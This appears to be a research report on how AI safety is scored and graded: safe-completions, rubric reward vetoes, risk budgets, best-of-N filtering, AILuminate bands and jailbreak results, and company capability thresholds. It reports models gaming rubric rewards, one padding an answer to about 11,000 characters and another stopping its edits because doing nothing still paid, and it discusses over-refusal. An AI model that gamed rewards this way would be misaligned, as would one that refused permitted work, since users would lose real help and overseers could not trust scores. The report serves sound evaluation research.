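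| Reviewers' judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These two models differ in many ways, but the matched pair showed a similar shift towards milder failures. On malicious requests about illicit activity, however, the matched safe-completions model was slightly less safe than its partner, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor.

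This is good evidence for the whole method, but not for multiplying two scores, because OpenAI also changed the example answers used in training to teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. Refusals can also be improved without a graded boundary. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between answering and refusing, and steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive suggestions.

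The helpfulness scale also makes the new method look better than it is. The scale ran from 1 to 4 and gave a flat refusal a 1 by definition. On malicious prompts, the matched safe-completions model gained more than a point, but some of that gain came from replacing flat refusals with politer ones that offer safety advice.

### Vetoes and penalties in rubric training

For tasks without a single correct answer, such as medical advice, developers often train models with a rubric. A judge model checks each answer against a list of criteria, and a formula turns the results into a reward. In that formula, a serious failure can either override the other criteria or just lower the reward.

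*HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, gives a model zero reward if it misses any safety-critical criterion. The models tested routinely met 10 of 11 criteria and still received zero. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) uses deductions that depend on severity, such as 3.0 for a suggestion that could be medically dangerous for the patient and 1.5 for a missed critical question. Only the largest deduction in each of two groups counts, so a model isn't penalized several times for one mistake that triggers several deductions.

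Some vetoes allow a minor shortfall. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions about images. Their rule cancels the reward if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, but it allows one to be partly met. The model scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with a simpler right-or-wrong reward, but several other parts of the training had changed too.

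The most informative comparison is in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which trained the same small model on medical questions with different ways of combining the criteria. The paper measured coverage, the model's score on detailed checklists like those used in training. It also measured appropriateness, the model's score on physician-written criteria held out of training, such as whether the answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care.

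| How the reward combined the criteria | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups, each all-or-nothing | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One all-or-nothing group for everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The weighted sum did worst because meeting easy criteria could make up for missing a critical one. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to see how the reward changed. Mentioning an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. After training on this reward, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question.

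Grouping the criteria stopped much of this, but making the groups all-or-nothing had no measurable benefit. The rewritten groups did about as well with partial credit, and the half-point difference is much smaller than the variation between training runs. The experiment gives some support for limiting how much helpfulness can offset harm, but none for a gate's sudden jump at the cutoff.

An all-or-nothing rule also gives a model less to learn from during training. When everything was in one group, all the answers the model wrote to the same prompt received the same reward about two thirds of the time. The training method relies on differences in reward between those answers, so the model learned nothing in these cases, much as model D's developer gets no credit for small improvements under the gate.

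None of the reward rules in the table brought appropriateness back to its level before training. Points from different groups still added up, so longer answers still earned more reward. On science questions, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups, so the wording of the criteria mattered there too.

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) gives stronger support to a hard rule. It used a rubric to reject sets of failed attempts before they could influence training, then compared this with adding graded rubric scores to the main reward. The combined reward did worse on medical questions and on revising paragraphs. On the revision task, the model eventually stopped making changes, because an unchanged paragraph still earned enough from the main reward to outweigh its poor rubric score. *CARE* (2026) uses a veto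 against such tricks, giving no reward to an answer that breaks an anti-cheating rule, however good the rest of it looks.

Giving important criteria more weight in a sum may not provide the same protection. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a reweighted sum scored 25.3 for appropriateness, no better than the original. The weights did matter in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which trained models that handle images and text. When safety and over-refusal had similar weights, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests, so the researchers made the safety weight much larger.

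Adjusting weights that are already reasonable may make little difference. *RUBAS* (2026) trained three models that carry out tasks with software tools and compared one fixed set of weights with weights that a judge chose for each task. Safety scores differed by at most 3 points, and the fixed weights did slightly better overall.

### A risk budget instead of a filter

Selection makes it possible to compare rules without retraining anything. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Safety Game*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, start with a list of candidate answers and a fallback, which is a bland refusal. A program scores each candidate for helpfulness and risk relative to the fallback, then gives each one a probability of reaching the user. It solves

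maximise the sum of p × m, while keeping the sum of p × r at or below T

where p is a candidate's probability, m is its extra helpfulness, r is its extra risk and T is the risk budget. If no mix of candidates fits the budget, the user gets the fallback. The name comes from treating the choice as a game against a user who may have good or bad intentions.

For example, suppose one answer has an extra helpfulness of 3 and an extra risk of 0.1, another has 4 and 0.4, and the budget for average extra risk is 0.2. A filter that rejects any answer riskier than 0.2 always shows the first answer. Under the budget, the program can show the second answer a third of the time, which raises average helpfulness to 3.33 and average risk to 0.2. But one user in three then gets an answer with twice the permitted average risk, and a designer worried about weapons instructions should not accept that.

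Nguyen and Tran-Thanh compared the rules on 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test in which people have labelled 16 answers to each request as harmful or safe. Every rule used the same risk scores from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

| Rule | Requests with a safe answer chosen | Expected share of harmful answers | How informative the refusals were (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
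| Lowest risk score wins | 436 | 15.7% | 1.99 |
| Filter at 0.5, then most helpful | 284 | 18.0% | 2.02 |
| Filter at 0.1, then most helpful | 338 or 392 | 10.9% | Not measured |
| Safety Game, budget −2 | 419 | 15.5% | 2.11 |

The paper's main text reports 338 safe choices for the best filter, 81 fewer than Safety Game's 419. A table in the same paper reports 392 for that filter, which would cut the lead to 27. Safety Game's count of safe choices is also hard to reconcile with its expected share of harmful answers. A share of 15.5% would mean about 68 harmful answers out of 440, but 419 safe choices leave only 21. The filter was safer than Safety Game on the expected share.

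A tighter budget of −5 avoids most of this difficulty. It produced 436 safe choices and an expected harmful share of 1.1%, both better than any of the filters achieved. Its refusals were only slightly less informative, at 2.005.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute the advantage to answers that people considered safe but the classifier scored as uncertain. A filter rejects each of these on its own score, while a budget can include one if the rest of the mix is safe enough. They also conclude that no filter could match Safety Game, but they tried no cutoff below 0.1. Picking the answer with the lowest risk score produced 436 safe choices from the same scores, so a stricter filter might have done much better.

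Every request in this comparison was unsafe, and the safe answers were refusals, so the result doesn't show that a budget recovers useful answers to legitimate questions. Safety Game and the filter performed almost the same on 100 ordinary and borderline prompts, where there were few risky answers to reject. On the 50 ordinary prompts, Safety Game's answers beat a reference answer 93% of the time and the filter's 95%, a difference of one prompt. On the 50 borderline prompts, the figures were 97% for Safety Game and 96% for the filter.

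The budget is still a hard limit, even though it applies to a continuous risk score. When more helpfulness requires more risk, the best mix uses the entire budget, so a tiny change in the scores can change the mix or send the user the fallback. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh therefore also tried a smooth penalty that begins before the budget runs out. On questions that invite common misconceptions, it scored 43.7% with a very small model, compared with 51.4% for a penalty that begins at the budget and rises in a straight line. With a larger model, the scores were 50.0% and 50.4%. Smoothing didn't help on this test, which measured truthfulness rather than safety.

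Poor risk scores worsened the results more. When the very small model scored the SORRY-Bench answers itself, Safety Game's expected share of harmful answers was 41.5%, worse than all six other methods, which ranged from 22% to 31%. Safety Game improved when Llama Guard supplied the scores, although Llama Guard agreed with the human labels only 75% of the time.

### When a filter lets a few bad answers through

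One common method of choosing among a model's answers uses a pass-fail safety cutoff. The model writes N answers, a safety classifier removes those it labels unsafe, and a reward model picks the best of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how the classifier's rare mistakes can come to dominate the results.

Suppose 1% of the answers a model writes are unsafe, pass the filter and also get a higher reward than any safe answer could. The chance that at least one of them appears among N answers is

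1 − 0.99^N

which is 63% for 100 answers and 99% for 500. Whenever one appears, it wins. The filter may be right about nearly every answer, but the reward model looks only for the highest score, so what matters is how the mistakes compare with the best safe answers.

In a simulation in the paper, the program can end up choosing mostly unsafe answers even though only some of them score so highly. The filter accepts 40% of the simulated answers (39% safe and 1% unsafe) and correctly rejects the other 60%. The safe answers are better, but the reward model's errors are five times larger on the unsafe ones, so it occasionally gives one a score that is far too high. When the program picks the highest-scoring accepted answer, about 2% of the accepted choices are unsafe if it has one answer to choose from, and more than 99.9% are unsafe if it has 8,192. If it instead picks at random from the accepted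 answers, the unsafe share stays near 2%.

The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write 256 answers to each of 714 harmful test prompts. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, a reward model chose from those that remained, and a separate classifier from HarmBench classified the chosen answers as safe or unsafe. As the number of answers to choose from increased from 1 to 256, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% to 13.4% with the Beaver reward model but fell from 9.1% to 6.8% with Skywork.

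The answers and the filter were identical, so only the ranking can explain the difference. At 256 answers, 1.6% of the selections were unsafe because the filter left no safe answer. In the other unsafe cases, a safe answer was available but an unsafe one had a higher reward. This happened in 11.7% of selections with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

The researchers also tried a softer selection rule that favors higher-scoring answers without always choosing the top one. It limits how far the odds can move from a random choice among the accepted answers. This caps how much the ranking can magnify the filter's mistakes, however many answers the model writes. When Beaver ranked the answers, the softer rule kept the unsafe share closer to that of a random choice. With Skywork, however, it chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for always taking the top one. Skywork usually ranked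 safe answers first, so choosing lower-ranked answers more often let more unsafe ones through.

The softer rule still uses the same sharp safety filter and changes only what happens afterwards, so this is not a test of a graded penalty for harm. A graded penalty could lower the score of an answer that barely passed the filter, but it would have little effect on one that the classifier had confidently mistaken for safe.

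The basic problem also arises when choosing between whole models. If a buyer tests ten models, each as helpful as B and with a true harm rate of 2.1%, each would have a 47% chance of passing the 2.0% gate. The chance that at least one passes is 99.8%, and that model would beat C. The more models the buyer tests, the more likely the winner is to be a very helpful one that passed the safety test by luck.

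### Graded scores and hard limits together

A designer can measure harm on a graded scale and still put a hard limit on it. *ShieldVLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, tested the two choices separately. When the researchers replaced a hard safety gate with an adjustable penalty on a navigation task, but kept the same danger predictor, the robot did worse on both success and safety. When they kept the gate but replaced graded severity scores with a yes-or-no collision signal, the robot did worse on both measures in one environment. Results were mixed in the others, where graded scores generally let the robot complete many more tasks, but less safely.

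The robot study therefore favours a hard limit on the decision and, less firmly, a graded measure of harm. Safe-completions also supports grading, though less clearly because OpenAI changed several things at once. Safety Game supports grading too, since its budget uses differences in risk that a filter discards. The case for hard limits rests mainly on the robot gate and on the revision task in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, where graded scores let a model benefit from doing nothing. The medical rubric experiment supports limits on compensation but does not favour either vetoes or partial credit.

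Safety Game failed when a very small model supplied the risk scores, and filtering became more or less safe depending on which reward model ranked the responses that passed the filter. Both results are about measurement and don't favour either kind of rule. A designer who sees results like these should improve the scores before changing the form of the rule.

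## Grading models in bands

A band is a range of harm rates that all receive the same grade. Bands have sharp lines between them, like a pass-fail cutoff, but a model whose harm rate rises past a line drops a grade and stays in the comparison. MLCommons, a nonprofit association that builds tests for AI systems, uses bands in AILuminate, a safety benchmark it launched in December 2024. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of MLCommons described the benchmark's subject as "AI product safety", meaning near-term hazards that a system's users face or pose.

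The official test sends a chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts in one language, 1,000 on each of 12 subjects such as hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. A group of judge models labels each response harmful or harmless.

### From a harm rate to a grade

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, set out the calculation:

1. Calculate the chatbot's harm rate.
2. Divide the harm rate by that of a reference system.
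3. Look up the grade for the resulting ratio. Only the top grade ignores the ratio and depends on the harm rate itself.

| Grade | Condition | Harm rates covered if the reference rate is 2.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Harm rate of 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less | Above 0.1%, up to 1.0% |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | Between 1.0% and 3.0% |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 | From 3.0% to just under 6.0% |
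| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 6.0% or more |

A chatbot gets one overall grade from all its responses and a separate grade for each subject.

MLCommons sets the reference using "accessible" models, which in this version have fewer than 15 billion weights and relatively open licences. It takes the two that do best on the test and uses the higher of their harm rates as the reference. The worse of the pair therefore has a ratio of exactly 1, so at least two accessible models always get Good or better. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and the grades to become harder to earn.

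The single overall grade is meant for people without technical training who face yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a system, buy it or allow its use. Specialists can look at the grades by subject.

### Models A to D with two different references

Suppose the best two accessible models have harm rates of 1.2% and 2.0%, so the reference rate is 2.0%. Then someone releases a new accessible model with a harm rate of 0.5%. The best two are now at 0.5% and 1.2%, and the reference rate falls to 1.2%.

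| Model | Harm rate | Ratio, reference 2.0% | Grade | Ratio, reference 1.2% | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9% | 0.95 | Good | 1.58 | Fair |
| B | 2.1% | 1.05 | Good | 1.75 | Fair |
| C | 0.4% | 0.20 | Very Good | 0.33 | Very Good |
| D | 6.0% | 3.00 | Poor | 5.00 | Poor |

With the reference at 2.0%, A and B get the same grade, so the sharp pass-fail split between them disappears. Their grades are also fairly stable. If the reference rate stays fixed, A would be graded Good again in about 97% of new 1,000-prompt tests and B in about 96%. Under the 2.0% gate, A would pass only 65% of the time and B 47%.

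D still faces a sharp cutoff, because one fewer harmful response (59 instead of 60) would lower its ratio to 2.95 and change its grade from Poor to Fair. If D were tested again, it would be graded Poor about 52% of the time. Its grade also depends on how the scale is worded. Ghosh and colleagues grade a ratio of exactly 3 as Poor, but MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines Poor as "more than 3x" the reference, which would make D Fair.

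When the reference falls to 1.2%, A and B drop to Fair although neither has changed. This may help a buyer choosing among current models, because it shows that better ones have appeared. But if a hospital had written "Good or better" into a three-year contract, its supplier would be in breach even though the model was the same.

A grade boundary can also fall between A and B again, depending on how the third company's reference model performed. At any reference rate from about 1.27% to 1.40%, B's two extra harmful responses make it Fair while A is Good.

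### Comparing models with one another

A fixed 2% cutoff becomes stricter whenever evaluators choose harder prompts or a stricter judge. Dividing by a reference system's rate reduces this effect, because the same change raises that rate too.

The drawback is that the boundaries depend on how well other models do and not on how much damage the harm causes. MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, a report on Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives the boundaries for each subject as harm rates. These include the strictest and the most lenient:

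| Subject | Reference rate | Upper limit of Very Good | Upper limit of Good | Start of Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.1% | 5.6% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% | 44.7% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 22.5% | 11.3% | 33.8% | 67.5% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 24.4% | 12.2% | 36.6% | 73.2% |

A chatbot with a 20% harm rate on both weapons and hate would be graded Good on weapons and Fair on hate. Weapons has the most lenient boundaries of the 12 subjects because the reference models did worst there. If help with weapons can cause a catastrophe, an evaluator would want the strictest boundaries there instead. The harm rates come from deliberately provocative prompts, not everyday use.

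Anyone who copies the scheme for a test with very low harm rates should also check how the fixed 0.1% limit fits with the ratios. If the reference rate falls to 0.2%, the Very Good band disappears. At 0.03%, a chatbot with 12 harmful responses out of 12,000 would be graded Excellent, and one with 13 would be graded Poor.

### The published grades

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English-language grades for 15 systems, all of them now old. Four are Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none is Excellent. Adding an output filter raised Ministral 8B and Mistral Large from Fair to Good, so the grade applies to the whole product, not just the model.

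A model can get different grades in different languages. MLCommons grades Google's Gemma 2 9b Very Good in English but Good in French. In a trial Chinese version of its benchmark, MLCommons put ten of 15 anonymous systems in the Good band, three above it and two below.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, adds Microsoft's Phi 4 to the Very Good group. It also grades Mistral Large with outside filters as Very Good, while the English list grades the same combination as Good. Neither source explains the difference.

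These grades are for ordinary harmful requests. MLCommons has a separate test for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. It uses the same grade boundaries for both tests, so a lower grade on the jailbreak test means more harmful responses. According to Stanford HAI, nearly every system's score dropped under attack, "some by a full tier or more", but in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of 39 systems lost at least one grade, and six of those lost two. No system did better than Good under attack.

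*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average harm rate roughly doubled, from 20.1% to 39.9%. Grades alone describe such a change poorly. The boundaries were 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, so a system whose harm rate rose from 22% to 24% would fall from Good to Fair, and so would one whose rate rose from 8% to 46%.

The newest version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026), tested eight models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. The average harm rate rose from 11.1% without jailbreaks to 18.7% with them. It rose by about 21 percentage points on average for the three smaller models, but fell for three of the five larger ones. A model may do better under attack because it detects the jailbreak or because it can't interpret the disguised request.

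The models, prompts, attacks and judge have all changed since 2025, so the lower figures don't show that models have become safer. The reference model changed too, so a Good from one version isn't equivalent to a Good from another. In the 2025 jailbreak test, the reference was one small open model that worked well enough to be useful. In 2026 it was the second-best accessible model, with "accessible" now meaning up to 31 billion weights. Only three models qualified, so the reference was the middle one.

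### How judge errors affect the grades

Ghosh and colleagues consider the judge the largest source of error they have observed. They tuned it to miss as few harmful responses as possible, so it flags many harmless ones. When they used the judge's error rates to estimate the range in which a system's true result might fall, that range could span several grades.

They expect the reference to cancel much of this error, since the same judge labels its responses too. If the judge misses half of every model's harmful responses, both harm rates halve and the ratio stays the same. But false alarms don't cancel. If the judge catches every harmful response but also flags 2% of the harmless ones, a reference system with a true rate of 2.0% would appear to be at 4.0%, C would go from 0.4% to 2.4%, and D from 6.0% to 7.9%. C's ratio would rise from 0.20 to 0.60, dropping it to Good, and D's would fall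 from 3.00 to 1.99, raising it to Fair.

False alarms of this kind push every ratio towards 1, the middle of the Good band. They may partly explain why so many systems are graded Good, though the systems may also just be similar.

The newer judges often make mistakes. On responses that people had labelled, Goel and colleagues' judge passed 17.1% of the harmful ones and flagged 29.7% of the harmless ones. For Maple and colleagues' judge, the figures were 16.4% and 37.9%. If that judge flagged 37.9% of harmless responses across the whole test, even a perfectly safe model would have a measured harm rate of 37.9%, about twice the average under attack. The judge must therefore flag a smaller share of harmless responses on the full test than on the labelled set, so nobody can use these error rates directly to correct the published harm rates.

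### Grading each response

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a later version might replace the yes-or-no label with a gradient. The standard that Maple and colleagues used is already partly graded. It scores most responses from 0 to 2 on how far they treat the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and again on how much practical help they give. But the harm rate includes only responses that score 2 on at least one scale, so a response with some general background on a crime counts the same as a flat refusal.

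Keeping those scores would preserve information, but people find them harder to agree on. When nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses, their reliability was 0.88 for the final yes-or-no verdict, 0.54 for acceptability and 0.63 for practical help. The sample is small, but it suggests that replacing a sharp line with a gradient would increase disagreement about individual responses, and an evaluator would need more reviewers per response to compensate.

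### Ranking on helpfulness within a band

AILuminate doesn't measure helpfulness. MLCommons acknowledges that a system could do well by producing nothing useful, though it considers such a system an outlier. A buyer who uses the grades to choose a model also needs a helpfulness score.

One way to rank the models is to sort them by grade, then by helpfulness within each grade. With the reference at 2.0%, the order is C, B, A, D. B now beats A, as its 22-point lead in helpfulness would suggest. C stays first because it is the only model graded Very Good, and D is last despite its score of 90. Each model's band is the same whatever it is compared with, so the ranking can't be circular, as it can when a buyer ignores small differences between pairs.

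As with the gate, extra harm doesn't count against a model until the model crosses a boundary, and then no gain in helpfulness can make up for it. B's developer could accept eight more harmful responses, 29 in all, for one more point of helpfulness, and B would stay Good and look better. But a model with 11 harmful responses and a perfect helpfulness score of 100 would rank below C, which has 4 harmful responses and a helpfulness score of 70.

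A buyer can reduce the problem inside a band by also deducting points for harm within it, for example 10 points per percentage point of harmful responses. B would then lose 8 points for eight more harmful responses, but the jump at the boundary would remain.

### Few wide bands or many narrow ones

The width of the bands decides how much helpfulness counts. This is how the four models rank under different sets of bands, with helpfulness deciding the order inside each:

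| Bands | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| One band for every harm rate | D, B, C, A |
| Two bands: up to 2.0%, and above it | C, A, D, B |
| AILuminate's five, with the reference at 2.0% | C, B, A, D |
| A new band every 0.5 percentage points | C, A, B, D |
| A separate band for each number of harmful responses | C, A, B, D |

With a single band, only helpfulness matters and the most harmful model ranks first. With very narrow bands, helpfulness only breaks ties. Half-point bands already put A back above B, because the boundary at 2.0% separates them. Replacing one large drop in score with many small ones doesn't keep B ahead of A if a small drop is still enough to put B behind.

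Chance can also easily put a model in the wrong band when bands are narrow. A model with a true harm rate of 2.25% is in the middle of a band from 2.0% to 2.5%, but a 1,000-prompt test would place it in a different band about 60% of the time. For a test of that size to place a model at the centre of a band correctly about 95% of the time, the band has to be roughly four standard errors wide, which is 1.8 percentage points near a harm rate of 2%. With 12,000 prompts, a width of half a point is enough. But a larger test doesn't correct the judge's errors, so AILuminate's designers have good reason not to use bands as narrow as their number of prompts would allow.

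When bands are wide, a testing flaw discovered later may not change a model's grade. Maple and colleagues found that one of their attacks had used a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B to write its prompts. They were also testing that model, so the attack might have made Qwen look worse than it was. They calculated that dropping the attack could lower Qwen's harm rate by at most a tenth of its share of harmless responses. That wasn't enough to change its grade, so they kept both the model and the attack.

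A wide band treats quite different models alike. Two models graded Good can differ almost threefold in harm rate, from just over half the reference rate to just under one and a half times it. This matters more when results bunch together. On HELM Safety, Stanford's leaderboard, most models released in 2024 and 2025 average between 0.90 and 0.98, according to Stanford HAI. One band from 0.90 upwards would include nearly all of them, and a buyer who ranked the models in it by helpfulness would in effect ignore safety. Narrower bands would separate the models partly by luck, so a harder test would help more than changing the width of the bands.

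### Printing the rate beside the grade

An evaluator can recover much of the lost information by publishing the harm rate, its margin of error and the reference rate next to the grade. B's entry would read "Good: 2.1% (1.4% to 3.2%), reference 2.0%". The range is a 95% confidence interval for a 1,000-prompt test, so B could conceivably belong in Fair. D's interval runs from 4.7% to 7.6%, so its Poor grade is doubtful.

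Some evaluators already publish the rates themselves. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The figure is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. Readers can see the fourfold difference and decide whether it matters, without anyone choosing a boundary.

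The margin of error is the hardest part to get right. An interval like B's covers only the chance variation from which prompts the evaluator drew. Maple and colleagues' judge returns a yes or a no with no confidence score, so any margin they published would also have left out the judge's mistakes. They decided not to publish individual models' harm rates by subject until they can report proper margins. A less cautious evaluator could publish the interval, label it as covering only the choice of prompts, and add the rate that a different judge gives for the same responses.

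### When a grade becomes a pass mark

Buyers can turn any boundary between bands back into a pass-fail cutoff, and MLCommons partly encourages this. Its FAQ describes Good as "the minimum acceptable level of safety" for a general-purpose chatbot. Goel and colleagues suggest that organisations use the grades to define their release criteria.

When the reference is 2.0%, a buyer who accepts only models graded Good or better is applying a cutoff of 3.0%, so a model with 29 harmful responses passes and one with 30 fails. If the buyer then ranks the accepted models on helpfulness alone, B comes first, C second and A third. When the reference falls to 1.2%, the cutoff falls to 1.8% and only C passes.

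This gate's cutoff moves without the buyer changing it. MLCommons ties every official score to a particular version of the benchmark, and a contract that requires a grade should name the version too. Naming the version fixes the prompts and the judge, but the contract should also state the reference rate or set the limit directly as a harm rate. A buyer who sets a harm rate no longer needs the grade for that decision, but has to defend the number without pointing to what other models achieve.

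## Using several thresholds with different consequences

Tiered thresholds are several cutoffs in ascending order, each with a consequence that the organisation decides in advance. A model that crosses the lowest cutoff might only need more testing, while one that crosses the highest is not released. AILuminate's grades also divide harm rates into ranges, but each buyer decides what to do about a grade.

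Suppose a company is considering whether to release Models A to D and sets cutoffs at 1%, 2% and 5%:

| Harm rate | What the company does | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | Releases the model to everyone | C |
| Above 1%, up to 2% | Runs extra tests for specific weaknesses, then releases it to everyone | A |
| Above 2%, up to 5% | Adds an output filter and releases it to vetted customers only | B |
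| Above 5% | Doesn't release it | D |

B's two extra harmful responses kept it from everyone under the 2.0% gate, but with several thresholds they keep it only from the general public, and vetted customers can still use it. Suppose the filter blocks a third of B's harmful responses and some good answers, lowering its harm rate from 2.1% to 1.4% and its helpfulness score from 84 to 80. Vetted customers then get a model whose helpfulness score is ten points higher than C's.

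The company has to decide which of B's two harm rates determines its tier. If it uses 1.4%, the rate with the filter, B moves into a tier that doesn't require a filter, and without the filter its harm rate returns to 2.1%. It makes more sense to base the tier on the rate without safeguards, then check separately that the safeguards work.

Chance matters less than it did under the gate. If B's true harm rate is 2.1%, a new 1,000-prompt test would put it in the second tier about 46% of the time and in the third about 53%, but would almost never block its release. D's developer also has a nearer target, since it needs to remove 10 of D's 60 harmful responses to reach vetted customers. Under the gate, it would have to remove 40 before anything changed.

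### Capability thresholds at OpenAI

AI companies' safety frameworks provide the longest record of tiered thresholds in use, but these thresholds concern dangerous capabilities, not harm rates. A capability threshold depends on what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, such as help a novice make a known biological weapon. Companies judge this from many tests and expert opinions, not a single percentage. Their record therefore can't show whether 2% is a good cutoff for a harm rate or whether tiers reduce harm, but it does show how organisations act when a result is close to a threshold they set themselves.

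OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, including persuasion. OpenAI could release a model if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing one rated high or lower.

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4o system card, a safety report from August 2024, that the model's persuasiveness had "marginally" crossed from low to medium risk. The test compared GPT-4o's political articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the human writing overall, but it was more persuasive in three of 12 cases. A model's overall rating was the highest of its four risk ratings, so this borderline result gave GPT-4o a medium rating.

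Crossing the threshold from low to medium risk didn't stop the release, because OpenAI's framework allowed it to release medium-risk models. If that threshold had been a pass-fail cutoff, OpenAI would have had to argue about whether three cases out of 12 were enough to block its new flagship model.

In April 2025 OpenAI reduced its levels to two, High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, so the threshold GPT-4o crossed no longer exists. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues still treated the April 2025 version as OpenAI's current framework in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

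### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

After two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it. Biology was its main example of this "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous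 results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

Ambiguity was one of three reasons for rewriting the policy. Another was a political climate hostile to regulation, and the third was that no company could provide the safeguards for the higher levels alone. For example, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

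The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument at each threshold that the risk is contained, and the policy no longer lists fixed controls for future levels. Anthropic also began publishing safety goals that it calls nonbinding and regular risk reports, some of which outside experts must review. The promise to pause now applies mainly when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors or when all of them have strong safeguards.

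Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since then. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) set a threshold at models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic conceded in the same month that many models already met this wording if taken literally.

Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May and kept the new wording in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July. A model now crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording requires a more capable model but a less destructive weapon, which only has to be comparable to COVID-19 in its consequences. An outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic corrected a badly worded threshold or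 moved one that its models had reached.

### An estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model can cross it by replacing all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold crossed if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

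The July version made the second condition harder to meet. Progress now has to be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed much, as well as double the rate it would expect without AI. The trend must also seem "likely" to lead to further acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it "could".

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that the acceleration in AI progress was less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the policy's example, a normal year of progress is equivalent to nine times more computing power, so a year at double the rate would be equivalent to 81 times more, and a year at 1.97 times the rate to about 76 times more. Nobody can measure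 AI progress precisely enough to distinguish those two figures.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from its public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

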